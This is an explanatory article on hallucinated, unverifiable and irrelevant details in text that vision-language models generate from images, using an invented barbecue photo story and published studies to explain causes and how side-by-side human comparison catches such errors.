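# Hallucinated and Irrelevant Details in Text Generated from Images, and How Side-by-Side Human Comparison Detects Them

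## What counts as an unsupported or irrelevant detail, and what side-by-side comparison is

A vision-language model is a program that takes one or more images, usually with a written prompt, and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, describe pictures for readers who cannot see them, and turn photo albums into stories. The text nearly always reads well, but models name objects that are not there, get colours and actions wrong, and add remarks that nobody asked for. Researchers call the unsupported content hallucination. One direct way to find it is to show people the image with two candidate texts and ask which is better, and why.

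A model has more room to go wrong in a long description than in a short caption. A short caption is a single sentence. Captions in MSCOCO, for years the standard collection of captioned photographs, average about ten words, according to *CapArena*, a large comparison of image descriptions (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025). A long description tries to cover the whole picture. The human-written descriptions in *ImageInWords* (Garg, Burns and colleagues, 2024) average 217 tokens (words or pieces of words), and one, about a fountain in Vienna, mentions the uneven mortar joints.

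Visual storytelling is the task of writing one connected story for an ordered sequence of images. In *Visual Storytelling*, Huang, Ferraro and colleagues (2016) built the first dataset for this task by asking crowd workers to pick at least five photographs from an online album and write a sentence or phrase for each. They contrast the phrase "sitting next to each other" in a caption with "having a good time" in a story. The second phrase goes beyond what the photograph shows, and a story needs phrases like it.

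### Two stories about a barbecue

Take an invented example. Five photographs from a barbecue show:

1. people round a fire pit
2. a hot dog on a stick
3. a woman in a red jacket laughing
4. two men seated beside a dog
5. embers and empty chairs

A model might write either of these stories about them.

Story A: "Friends gathered round the fire pit. They roasted hot dogs. Anna laughed at an old joke. The dog waited for scraps. By midnight everyone had gone home."

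Story B: "Friends gathered round the fire pit. They grilled steaks. A woman in a red jacket laughed. Two men played guitar. Fire pits need dry wood to burn well."

Both stories have five sentences, one for each photograph, and both read smoothly. A reader could not tell which to trust without seeing the photographs.

### Kinds of unsupported detail

A hallucination is content in the text that the image contradicts or does not support. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, a dataset of 20,000 responses to questions about images, in which people marked the errors. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, researchers at first looked mainly for objects that a caption mentions but the image lacks. They later added wrong attributes,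 wrong relations between objects and, in some papers, any inaccuracy.

The steaks in Story B are a contradicted detail, a hallucination that the image shows to be false. The food in photograph 2 is a hot dog, and the sentence belongs to that photograph, so it gets the food wrong even if steaks were cooking out of frame. The guitar is another contradicted detail, since the men in photograph 4 are sitting beside a dog and have no guitar.

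The phrase "by midnight" in Story A is different because it is an unverifiable detail, one that the image neither confirms nor rules out. Embers and empty chairs do not show what time it was. The "old joke" is also unverifiable, because a photograph of a laugh does not show what caused it.

The task sometimes calls for unverifiable details. A story may call the woman in photograph 3 Anna, although nothing in the photograph gives her name. Huang and colleagues found that personal names were among the words most typical of stories as opposed to captions, along with "today", "went" and "decided". Such a name is an acceptable inference, an unverifiable detail that the task allows, and raters should not count it against the story. The same guess would be a serious error in a caption for a newspaper's picture archive.

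A detail can be acceptable in a story even if the picture doesn't support it. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to mark "This is a beach in Thailand" when the photograph shows a generic tropical beach, but not "This is a street in Paris" when the Eiffel Tower stands in the background, because the tower is evidence of the location. Similarly, the empty chairs in photograph 5 are decent evidence that people had left, so raters can accept that part of Story A's ending without making an exception for invented details. They would need such an exception to accept the name Anna. Under the strict rules that Mickus and colleagues wrote for answering questions about images, a rater would have to mark the name as an error.

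An irrelevant detail may be true but does not serve the description or story. For example, Story B's last sentence, about fire pits burning better with dry wood, is true but does not belong there. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) sorts hallucinations into conflicts with the image and conflicts with established knowledge of the world, and the firewood sentence is neither. Under the strict rules, it might count as an outside fact because it cannot be verified from the image, but it bothers readers because they wanted to know how the evening ended. Visible facts can be irrelevant too. If Story B had included the number of chairs in photograph 5, the count could have been right and still out of place.

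Last, an omission is something important in the image that the text leaves out. Story B omits the dog and the ending, and Story A omits the two men. Mickus and colleagues exclude omissions from their definition of hallucination because their annotators judge whether a response is true, not whether it is complete. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) similarly point out in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* that captions are summaries, so readers do not expect them to mention every object.

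Omission matters too, because the easiest way to avoid false details is to include hardly any details. One early system that Huang and colleagues tested described five photographs in sentences like "This is a picture of a family. This is a picture of a cake." Even if every sentence were true, the result would not be a good story. Cheng and colleagues give a subtler example, in which two models described a mural. One called the painted figure a woman, and the other called it a deity or spiritual figure in the style of traditional Asian art. "Woman" was accurate, but the annotator preferred the other description because it was more informative.

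### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Much of the literature divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, an older pair of terms whose meaning has changed twice. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied the terms to one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, while an extrinsic one adds material that cannot be inferred from it. One system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but does not say that he had ever held it.

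In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) kept these terms but defined them differently. A hallucination is intrinsic if the source contradicts it and extrinsic if the source can neither support nor contradict it. The phrase about Khan therefore looks extrinsic, since the article leaves the question open. Their example for images is a photograph of a chest of drawers. A caption that puts a mirror or a football on top of the chest is intrinsic, because anyone can see that neither is there. A caption that puts letters inside the drawers is extrinsic, because nobody can tell. In the barbecue example, the steaks are intrinsic because the image contradicts them, and Anna is extrinsic because the image can't verify that detail.

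Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) redefined both terms again in *HalluLens*, a benchmark for text-only models. They use "intrinsic" for content that the input contradicts or doesn't support, and "extrinsic" for content inconsistent with the model's training data. Under these definitions, a rater could classify both the steaks and Anna as intrinsic. Later work has adopted this usage, including *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), so readers need to check what "extrinsic" means in a recent paper. "Contradicted" and "unverifiable" avoid this problem because they describe only how the text relates to the picture.

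Unverifiable details should not be treated as probably fine. Maynez and colleagues checked the extrinsic hallucinations in their summaries against facts outside the articles and found that more than 90% were wrong. That figure does not carry over directly to stories, because there is mostly no fact against which to check an invented detail such as a character's name. For a long description that someone will rely on, though, news summaries are probably a closer comparison than stories.

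### Three ways of asking people

In a side-by-side comparison, a rater (a person who judges the texts) sees the image or images with two texts and says which is better, either overall or on a named criterion. Garg and colleagues asked raters about five criteria, including hallucinations, on a scale from a strong preference for one description, through no preference, to a strong preference for the other. The result can depend on the criterion, because a text can be more detailed without being more accurate. When Garg and colleagues compared their descriptions with those in an earlier dataset called DCI, raters judged the new descriptions more specific in 88% of cases but had no preference on hallucinations in 48%.

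In absolute rating, the rater scores one text alone. Huang and colleagues asked five people how strongly they agreed that, if the photographs were their own, they would like to use such a story to share the experience with friends, then averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Story A might get a 4 and Story B a 2, but a reader could not tell from the scores that the steaks contributed to the difference.

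In span marking, the rater highlights the words that are wrong. Under the guidelines of Mickus and colleagues, the rater marks the smallest stretch of text that someone would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct, and labels the type of error. In Story B, a rater would mark "steaks" and "played guitar". Raters can agree on an error but disagree about how much text to mark. When a model answered that a black sheep was grazing, all three annotators objected, but one marked four separate phrases, another marked two longer stretches, and the third marked the entire answer.

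Each method suits different purposes, and researchers combine them or switch between them. Cheng and colleagues, for example, started with scores from 1 to 5 but switched to side-by-side comparison.

Side-by-side comparison produces votes, which are easy to count. It becomes qualitative when someone reads the votes together with the raters' reasons, the texts and the pictures. Suppose three raters all prefer Story A. One objects to the steaks in Story B, another objects to the firewood, and the third prefers Story A because it has an ending. A count of three to zero doesn't distinguish between the contradicted detail, the irrelevant detail and the omission, which each need a different fix.

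Cheng and colleagues print some of their text pairs with the annotator's reason for choosing one over the other. In one pair, a model described a kitten standing on its hind legs to take a stick from a dog, while a human writer described it leaping at the dog's face. The annotator chose the human text for its "more accurate and vivid description of the cat's posture". That reason mixes accuracy with style, as reasons often do, but it refers to a specific detail that readers can check in the photograph.

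In *Not (yet) the whole story*, Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle (2024) call their comparison of human and model stories "qualitative". The best models came very close to human writers on automatic scores for coherence, repetition and fit with the images, but raters preferred the human stories by a significant margin. The scores had missed a difference that mattered to raters, and a count of preferences alone would not identify it.

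### Why the reference is a person looking at the picture

For years, the usual test of a caption was to compare its words with captions that people had written for the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues show that this test can favor a caption with an invented detail. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there was no bench. Another correctly wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone". CIDEr, a widely used overlap score, gave the false caption 0.87 and the true one 0.54. METEOR, another overlap score, ranked the true caption higher, but only by 0.26 to 0.23.

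A reference text contains only what one person chose to mention. Suppose the reference for the barbecue reads "We sat round the fire, ate hot dogs and went home late." One candidate correctly adds that a dog sat by the men, and another wrongly adds that the men played guitar. Neither detail is in the reference, so counting shared words can't distinguish the true one from the false one. More references would help only if one of their writers had mentioned the dog.

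Training a model to raise its overlap score can even increase hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues compared two versions of one captioning model using CHAIR, their automatic measure of hallucinated objects. The version trained to maximise CIDEr had the higher CIDEr score, but 13.6% of its captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary version.

Stories are even harder to score by overlap because many different stories can suit the same sequence of images, as Surikuchi and colleagues point out. Huang and colleagues compared overlap scores with human ratings on 3,000 stories and found weak correlations of 0.22 for METEOR and 0.08 for BLEU, another common score, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The raters judged how much they would like to use a story, not whether it was accurate, so the result is better evidence that overlap scores miss qualities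 of stories in general than that they miss false details. Huang and colleagues concluded that human judgement was the most reliable way to evaluate stories.

A rater can check for visible details by looking at the photographs, regardless of any written account of the evening. For example, the dog is in photograph 4 and the guitar is not. Looking does not settle whether the woman's name is Anna, so for details like that the rater needs a rule about what a story may invent.

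## How models come to add details the picture does not support

The steaks and the guitar in Story B are typical model mistakes. People grill steaks at barbecues and play guitars around fires, so both details suit the scene even though the photographs show something else. Models make such mistakes largely because of how they generate text.

### Writing one token at a time

A vision-language model first converts the image into numbers. In LLaVA, an open model that appears in many hallucination studies, a component called a vision encoder produces a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). Another layer turns these into image tokens, which a language model can process alongside words. The prompt becomes a sequence of text tokens. Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models*, set out what happens next:

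1. The model combines the image tokens, the prompt and the text it has written so far into a single vector.
2. From that vector it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.
3. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. It chooses a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and returns to step 1.

In symbols, the probability of writing token *w* at step *t* is

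$$p(y_t = w \mid v, x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_{t,w})}{\sum_{w'} \exp(z_{t,w'})}$$

where *v* stands for the image tokens, *x* for the prompt, *y* with the subscript *<t* for the text so far, and *z* for the scores.

The image can only raise or lower the scores of possible next words, which also depend on the prompt and the earlier text. Suppose a model has written "They grilled" about photograph 2. In ordinary English, "steaks" is a likely next word. If the hot dog on its stick is small or blurred, the image may not raise the score of "hot" above that of "steaks". The model then writes "steaks", which influences the words that follow, and no step compares the finished sentence with the image.

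### Objects and actions that usually occur together

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, which introduced a correction method called LURE, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested whether models tend to invent objects that often occur with the other objects in a description. For each pair of objects, they divided the number of descriptions that mention both by the sum of the numbers that mention each. If 100 descriptions mention a fire pit, 100 mention steaks and 40 mention both, the pair scores 40/200, or 0.2. For each description, they then added up the scores of the pairs that included an invented object. Descriptions with hallucinations tended to have higher totals.

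Zhou and colleagues also give a simplified mathematical model of how this could happen. Grass and sky often appear together, so the model's score for sky includes some of the evidence for grass. If the image gives grass a score of +3 and sky a score of −2, the total for sky is +1, and the model mentions sky even though the evidence in the image is against it. They prove that, under their assumptions, training on data where the two objects appear together less often reduces this error.

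Rohrbach and colleagues found that the captioning models of 2018 tended to invent a laptop when the picture contained a cat, and a chair when it contained a dog. Furniture made up between 20% and 50% of the invented objects, and nearly every model invented dining tables more than anything else. Almost all the models hallucinated more when tested on object combinations that were missing from the training pictures. For one model, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

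Actions follow the same pattern. In *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images*, You, Yao and colleagues (2025) calculated a similar score for actions in descriptions of image sequences. Scores were mostly between 0.05 and 0.15 for descriptions without invented actions, and above 0.4 for those with them. *Mementos* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 4,761 image sequences, gives an example. A robot arm opened a drawer by gripping its side, but OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote that the arm appeared to grasp the handle. People and robots usually open drawers by the handle, and this drawer did end up open, so a reader could easily accept the sentence.

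### Language habits that outweigh weak visual evidence

A captioning model could invent an object by misreading the image or by following common phrasing. To separate these causes, Rohrbach and colleagues built two helper models. One predicted the objects in the image from the image alone, and the other predicted the caption's next word from the preceding words alone. They checked which helper's predictions better matched the captioning model's mistakes.

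In one case, the captioning model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although the picture showed no fork. The image-only helper predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the words-only helper ranked "fork" first, ahead of "spoon" and "bowl". The captioning model therefore seems to have added the fork because the word fit its usual phrasing.

Rohrbach and colleagues repeated the comparison on versions of one captioning model that received less and less visual information. The full version invented an object in 10.8% of captions. This rose to 14.2% without the model's attention mechanism, which gives more weight to some regions of the image than others, and to 25.7% when the model also lost the features that record where things are in the image. The versions that hallucinated more made mistakes closer to those of the words-only helper. This is strong evidence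 about cause, because the researchers changed the visual information themselves. However, the models were much smaller than today's and had a different design.

Results from newer models fit the same explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that most words for invented objects had a low probability when the model wrote them. That would happen if the image gave weak evidence and several words were about equally likely. A sentence can therefore sound confident even when the model gave a low probability to some of its words.

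### Attention to the image as the text grows

Current models also use attention, and they apply it to text as well as images. As a model produces each token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the total weight on the image tokens at each step, mainly in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023, but also in other models. In every model tested, the share of attention on the image fell as the answer got longer. Invented objects clustered late in the answer, where that share was low.

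The image's share of the model's attention falls partly because the total is fixed and each new word takes some of it. The share can therefore shrink even if the model still gets the information it needs from the image. Late errors could also occur because a description usually moves from the main subject to the background, where objects are smaller and harder to recognise.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that attention itself matters. As the model wrote, they carried forward its earlier focus on the image and made its separate attention mechanisms concentrate on the same regions. Hallucinations fell substantially without any retraining. Because they made both changes at once, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from preventing the drop in attention to the image.

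Zhou and colleagues also found that invented objects were concentrated towards the end of long descriptions. Rohrbach and colleagues found them at the sixth word on average, in captions that averaged nine words. This is weaker evidence, because English captions often put correct objects late too. Rohrbach and colleagues also found no obvious link between a model's average caption length and how often it hallucinated, although all their captions were short.

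### Training texts that contain guesses, and rewards

Models may also learn to guess from the texts they train on. The crowd workers who wrote the first visual storytelling dataset used phrases like "having a good time" and gave people names. A model trained to predict such sentences learns to write things that the image does not show. The same can happen with plain captions. Under the marking rules of Mickus and colleagues, "The man is a teacher" is an error unless the image makes it very clear, for example by showing him in front of a classroom of students. But someone who knows the man could truthfully write that caption for a photograph of him at a bus stop. A model trained on that photograph and caption would learn to produce the word "teacher" when nothing in the image supports it.

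This explanation is plausible, but the experiments by Rohrbach et al., Zhou et al. and You et al. do not separate it from other possible causes. A direct test would be to train two models on the same pictures, one with texts that include guesses and one with texts that do not.

There is better evidence about rewards, the scores that some training methods try to raise. The captioning model that hallucinated more after training to raise its CIDEr score was one of five that Rohrbach and colleagues tested this way. The share of captions with an invented object rose for three models, fell slightly for one and stayed the same for the other. They suggest that CIDEr does not penalise invented objects enough. They also looked at a model trained against a second program that tried to tell the model's captions from human ones. The share of its captions with invented objects fell from 10.7% to 8.2%,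 perhaps because an invented object is a strong clue that a machine wrote the caption.

These results show that the effect on hallucination depends on whether false objects lower the reward. Neither reward was for detail as such, so whether rewarding detail causes hallucination remains untested here.

A prompt that asks for detail gives a model more chances to be wrong. You et al. suggest this is one reason two LLaVA models, which write elaborate descriptions, invented more actions than the terser Qwen2.5-VL. But these models differ in many other ways. A more informative test would ask one model for short and long descriptions of the same images and compare the errors per statement. If that rate stayed the same, the extra errors would come simply from saying more.

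### Snowballing

Snowballing happens when a model generates a false statement and then generates more text that assumes it is true. This happens because each new token depends on the text so far.

Rohrbach and colleagues saw this within single captions. They prevented a captioning model from naming objects absent from the image, and compared the results with its normal captions. The words after an invented object differed 47.3% of the time. Some of the differences were further errors. For instance, an invented dog could lead to an invented frisbee.

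In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in conversations. For each of 4,973 questions about photographs, they used ChatGPT to write a description containing a false statement about the subject of the question. They then asked each model the same question twice, first with only the image, and then after adding the false description to the conversation as the model's own earlier answer.

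LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 71.2% of the questions correctly when they were asked alone, but only 15.0% after the false description. It switched to the planted answer on 78.2% of the questions it had first answered correctly. GPT-4V's accuracy fell much less, from 60.5% to 52.0%. Its score without the description was low partly because it refused to answer about 12% of the questions.

Zhong and colleagues checked whether a longer conversation would confuse the models regardless of its content. When they replaced the false description with an irrelevant exchange, LLaVA-1.5-7B still scored 65.4%. With a true description it scored 89.3%, higher than with the image alone. The model evidently relied on the text whenever it contained an answer, whether or not that answer matched the image.

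Planted errors are artificial, and a model's own mistakes may be subtler or easier to abandon. In a smaller test, Zhong and colleagues used errors that GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and another model had made while describing images. They chose questions that the models could answer correctly without the mistaken description in the conversation. When it was included, more than 59% of the answers repeated the mistake.

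*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six turns and newer models. The user first asks something basic about the image, then asks about finer details. The third question contains a false premise. For the barbecue, the user might ask why one of the men is playing the guitar. In the fourth turn, the user refers back to the false detail with a word like "it", and in the fifth, the user asks the model to draw a conclusion from that detail. In the sixth, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 2,000 conversations for five of the 11 models tested.

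| Model | Turn 1: basic question | Turn 2: finer detail | Turn 3: false premise | Turn 5: conclusion from it | Turn 6: look again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 33.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 61.3 | 65.2 | 76.4 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 62.6 | 78.3 |

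The questions differ in kind from turn to turn, so a drop in performance between turns does not measure snowballing alone. Every model in the table did much worse on the second turn than on the first, before the false premise appeared. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the growing conversation, but questions about fine details may simply be harder.

Comparing models on the same turn is safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 were almost equally accurate on the first turn, but by the fifth Gemini was correct 10.6% of the time and Kimi 65.2%. Resisting a false statement seems to be a different ability from recognising what is in a picture.

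The recovery on the sixth turn suggests that the image information remained available to the models throughout. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the accumulated text had suppressed it. But a reminder may not always be enough. When Zhong and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5-7B to answer based on the image, its score after a false description fell from 15.0% to 13.4%. Some of the recovery in MM-Snowball may come from the sixth question being easier than the fifth.

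### Errors across a sequence of images

A model describing a sequence of images can also get actions wrong. In an example from You et al., an adult and a child stand at a sink. The model wrote that the child washed a white bowl, but the bowl was just sitting on the table. Every object in the sentence was real, but the model had connected them with something that people often do at a sink.

In *Mementos*, Wang and colleagues tested nine models from around the start of 2024 and found that all of them did worse on actions than on objects. GPT-4 extracted the objects and actions from each model's description, and the researchers matched them against those in a human description. On sequences from everyday life, GPT-4V's F1 score, which combines completeness and correctness, was 53.5% for objects and 33.6% for actions. The scoring counted true details as wrong if the human writer had left them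 out, so these scores understate how accurate the descriptions were.

In one example, a model mistook the setting for a tennis court, and the error spread to its description of a person, who it said was holding a racket and apparently playing tennis. Across the benchmark, errors about objects and errors about actions were only weakly correlated, with coefficients mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. For robot arms, the correlation was close to zero in GPT-4V and Gemini, probably because those models nearly always recognised the arm.

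Wang and colleagues also interpreted lower recall on sequences with more events as evidence of snowballing. Recall is the share of objects or actions in the human writer's description that also appear in the model's. It falls when a model leaves things out, and a longer sequence has more to leave out, so the tennis court example is better evidence of snowballing.

In a more direct experiment, You et al. divided each image sequence into ten equal parts, blurred one part or covered some of it, and measured how often the model invented actions. Disturbing the first tenth increased invented actions the most. Disturbing the middle had a smaller effect, and disturbing the end had almost none.

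The paper reports that noise in the first tenth "accounts for 76.7%" of all invented actions and that the middle images contribute 42%. These cannot be shares of one total because they add up to more than 100%. The chart's caption describes rates of invented actions after each disturbance, so 76.7% is probably how often the model invented actions after the early images were disturbed. The order of the three effects is safer to use than the percentages.

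Snowballing would produce that order. If a model mistook the barbecue in photograph 1 for a campsite, it could put tents and hikers in the next four sentences. A mistake about the embers in photograph 5 could not affect later sentences, because that photograph is the last.

### Irrelevant remarks

The causes above explain false details better than irrelevant ones. The firewood sentence in Story B is true, so a model could write it without misreading anything.

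Wang and colleagues print three descriptions by GPT-4V that contain remarks of this kind, while the human descriptions of the same images report only who did what. Asked what was happening in a series of photographs of men on an outdoor staircase, the model ended by saying that "the overall mood is light-hearted" and that the men were sharing a moment of camaraderie. It ended its description of the robot arm with a comment on the arm's range of motion, and its description of a comic with a statement of the comic's message.

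A remark that looks like harmless filler can be a sign of an earlier mistake. GPT-4V described two men in a playful mock fight and remarked on the light-hearted mood. The human writer saw one man slowly climbing the stairs, holding the railings and talking with a second man, while a third watched from the door. The remark about mood depended on a fight that never happened.

*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to detect hallucinations automatically, which used the dataset of Mickus and colleagues. The paper reports that annotators sometimes marked correct general knowledge as hallucination because it was hard to verify from the image, particularly correct guesses about where a photograph was taken. The dataset has labels for invention, wrong description, misread text, miscounting and other hallucinations, but none for irrelevance, so an annotator who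 disliked the firewood sentence would have to call it a hallucination or leave it unmarked.

This evidence is thin because Wang and colleagues chose their three examples to illustrate hallucination, so the examples show that irrelevant remarks occur but not how often. The idea that models add filler to reach a certain length is even more tentative. A model that has learned to write a full paragraph may well keep going after it has described what is visible, and general remarks are an easy way to do so. Testing this would require asking models for texts of different lengths and counting the sentences that raters would cut.

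### How often current models go wrong

Current models still make mistakes on simple visual questions that people answer reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that people find easy. Given several tries, the models could solve nearly every prompt, but their answers varied substantially between tries and when a prompt changed slightly. Most of the inconsistency was in basic visual perception, where extra reasoning gave only limited help. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models on 2,876 short visual questions, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that ordinary people can do reliably.

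Hallucinations are more common in longer answers. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), another entry in the same competition, reports that 74.7% of the responses in the English training data contained at least one marked hallucination. Wrong descriptions of visible things made up 44.1% of the labels, and invented details made up 40.4%. The responses do not all come from the strongest current models, and the annotators often disagreed. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* reports that between 80% and 86% of the text flagged as hallucinated was marked by only one annotator in three.

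A model can answer single questions accurately and still make frequent errors in long descriptions. If it gets each statement right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, a description with ten statements will be entirely correct about 74% of the time, and one with 40 statements about 30% of the time. Real errors are not independent. In the competition data, the worst tenth of responses contained more than half of the hallucinated text. Because errors cluster in this way, more descriptions would be free of errors than the calculation suggests, while some would contain many.

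The closest figures for stories come from You and colleagues, who tested models on the first visual storytelling dataset. Even with their correction method, about a quarter of Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions and about 40% of those from two LLaVA models contained an invented action. These models are now old, and newer ones probably do better.

### Where a rater should look

A rater should be most suspicious of details that fit the scene well, such as steaks at a barbecue, a guitar by a fire or a handle on a drawer, because they are easy to accept without checking. It helps to list what is in the photograph before reading the text, because a rater who reads the text first may assume that the objects it mentions are there.

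Verbs need a separate check. A rater reading "Two men played guitar" can confirm that photograph 4 shows two men and still miss that they are only sitting. Colours, positions and other attributes also need checking, since wrong descriptions of real things are at least as common as invented things in the data of Mickus and colleagues.

Raters should read the end of a long description as carefully as the beginning, though they may be inclined to skim it when tired. In a story, they should also check the first sentence closely, because later sentences may build on it. After finding one error, they should look for others that depend on it. For example, if a story invents a guitar, any later sentence about the song being played on it is also false, and a closing remark about the musical evening has no basis.

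A rater can start in these places but still has to check the rest. Rohrbach and colleagues found that some invented objects did not fit the scene, including a bed in a bathroom.

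## Why invented details are harder to catch in stories about several pictures

A rater checks a caption by comparing one text with one picture. A story about five photographs of a barbecue is harder to check because the rater has to compare each sentence with the right photograph and also judge how the story connects the photographs. None of the photographs shows those connections, and the rater also has to accept some invention in a story.

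Model-written stories also tend to be long. *Humans vs Vision-Language Models* (Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared human stories about sequences of film stills with stories that five models wrote from nearly the same instructions. The human stories averaged 76 words and the model stories 177, so a rater has more than twice as much text to check.

### Names, motives and events between the pictures

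No photograph shows what happened between photographs 4 and 5 of the barbecue. Story A fills the gap with "By midnight everyone had gone home", but a model could just as well write "After a quarrel, everyone went home early." The empty chairs neither support nor rule out a quarrel, and looking harder at the photographs won't settle the question, so the rater needs a rule, as with Anna's name.

The same thing happens with real photographs. VIST, a dataset that Huang and colleagues built from online albums, has about 50,000 stories whose photographs are still available. Surikuchi and colleagues print several models' stories about one set of photographs, which shows a barbecue. In LLaVA's story, an eager friend drops a hot dog into the fire, causing "a burst of flames and laughter". Another model's captions for the same photographs mention a hot dog on a stick over a fire and a woman making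 a surprised face. A dropped hot dog is a plausible explanation for her expression, but many other things could have surprised her.

Invented motives are harder to recognise than an invented name like Anna, because a face often gives some evidence for a motive. The woman in photograph 3 is laughing, so "Anna was happy" is a fair reading. "Anna was happy to see her old friends again" adds a history that nobody can see, and a rater may accept the whole sentence because the first half is right.

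### A detail from the wrong picture

Suppose a story describes photograph 4 with the sentence "Two men in red jackets sat beside the dog." Photograph 4 shows the men and the dog, and the woman in photograph 3 is wearing a red jacket. If the men are wearing something else, their red jackets are a contradicted detail, even though everything in the sentence matches something in the five photographs. A rater who has just looked through all five will remember a red jacket and may not check who wore it.

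Other misplaced details are less clearly wrong. "The dog watched the hot dogs cook" puts the dog in photograph 2, which shows only a hot dog on a stick. The dog could have been sitting out of frame, so a rater can't verify the detail and could reasonably accept it in a story.

In *LIVE*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep track of which picture contains what. They put everyday photographs into groups of four, some similar and others unrelated, and wrote 42,038 yes/no questions about them. A question might ask whether an object appears in image A, or in each of images A and B. One concern was that a model shown several similar street scenes might claim that they all contain a red car that appears in only one.

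The extra pictures interfered. When a question concerned a single image, removing two of the other three improved the F1 score of 10 of the 11 models for similar photographs and 9 of the 11 for unrelated ones. The gain averaged only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the largest was 0.096. Shuffling the images made little difference. Surprisingly, most models made more errors with unrelated photographs than with similar ones.

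Qiao and colleagues also conclude that models do worse as a question covers more images, but their results are more mixed. With unrelated photographs, one model, InternVL-2.5-8B, correctly answered 83.5% of questions about one image, 75.0% about two, 77.9% about three and 81.4% about all four. The evidence is clearer for longer sequences, where accuracy fell between five and ten images for all 11 models with unrelated photographs and for nine with similar ones.

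LIVE used yes/no questions instead of stories, and a wrong answer does not show whether the model took the detail from a neighbouring picture. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, are no longer the strongest. The results still suggest that a model can describe a photograph correctly when it is shown alone but get it wrong when it is part of a set.

### Who "she" is

Suppose a story begins "Anna lit the fire", because photograph 1 shows a woman in a blue coat lighting it. The sentence for photograph 3 is "She laughed at an old joke." Each sentence fits its own photograph, but the woman in photograph 3 is wearing a red jacket. She may be someone else, or Anna in different clothes. A rater who checks one sentence at a time would see a woman laughing and accept the sentence. To tell whether she is Anna, the rater has to compare the faces in the two photographs.

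Plural pronouns are even vaguer. "They roasted hot dogs" in Story A seems to refer to all the friends, but photograph 2 shows only a hot dog on a stick, with nothing to identify who was holding it.

Oliveira and de Matos (2025), in *StoryReasoning Dataset*, tried to prevent these mix-ups by training a model to track who is who. Before writing, the model fills in a table for each image and gives every person and object a label that should stay the same across images. As it writes, it attaches these labels to the words that refer to each person or object, including pronouns. In the barbecue story, the woman in the red jacket might be "char1", and a reader could check whether each "she" had that label.

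Oliveira and de Matos trained the model on 4,178 machine-written stories about film stills, in which software had matched people across images by their faces and general appearance. Pronouns made up 46% of all references to characters in these stories. About 92% of the uses of "he" and "she" had a label, but only 58% of the uses of "they" did. The researchers warn that the matching can also confuse people who look alike, such as twins, and in one of their examples a partly visible person received a new label.

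The trained model, Qwen Storyteller, averaged 3.56 hallucinations per story, compared with 4.06 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the model it was based on. The table shows the averages by type.

| Type of hallucination | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen Storyteller |
|---|---|---|
| Objects or people not in any image | 1.84 | 1.54 |
| Wrong attributes, such as colour or size | 1.47 | 1.28 |
| Wrong relationships, including actions | 0.60 | 0.63 |
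| Invented background or setting | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Total | 4.06 | 3.56 |

Language models, not human raters, counted the errors. Oliveira and de Matos name four models as judges but report agreement among three. Their agreement on hallucinations was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so the improvement of half an error per story is uncertain. Errors about relationships, including who did what to whom, did not fall, although keeping track of people might be expected to help most with those.

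Under the definition in the first row of the table, a person or object counts as hallucinated only if it appears in none of the images, so moving the dog from photograph 4 to photograph 2 would not count as an object error.

Model stories may also give a rater more to keep track of. Ilinykh and colleagues used software to group the words in each story that refer to the same person or thing. Human stories averaged 3.8 such groups, and the five models' averages ranged from 4.6 to 7.1. The model stories were longer, which probably explains part of the difference.

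### Order and cause

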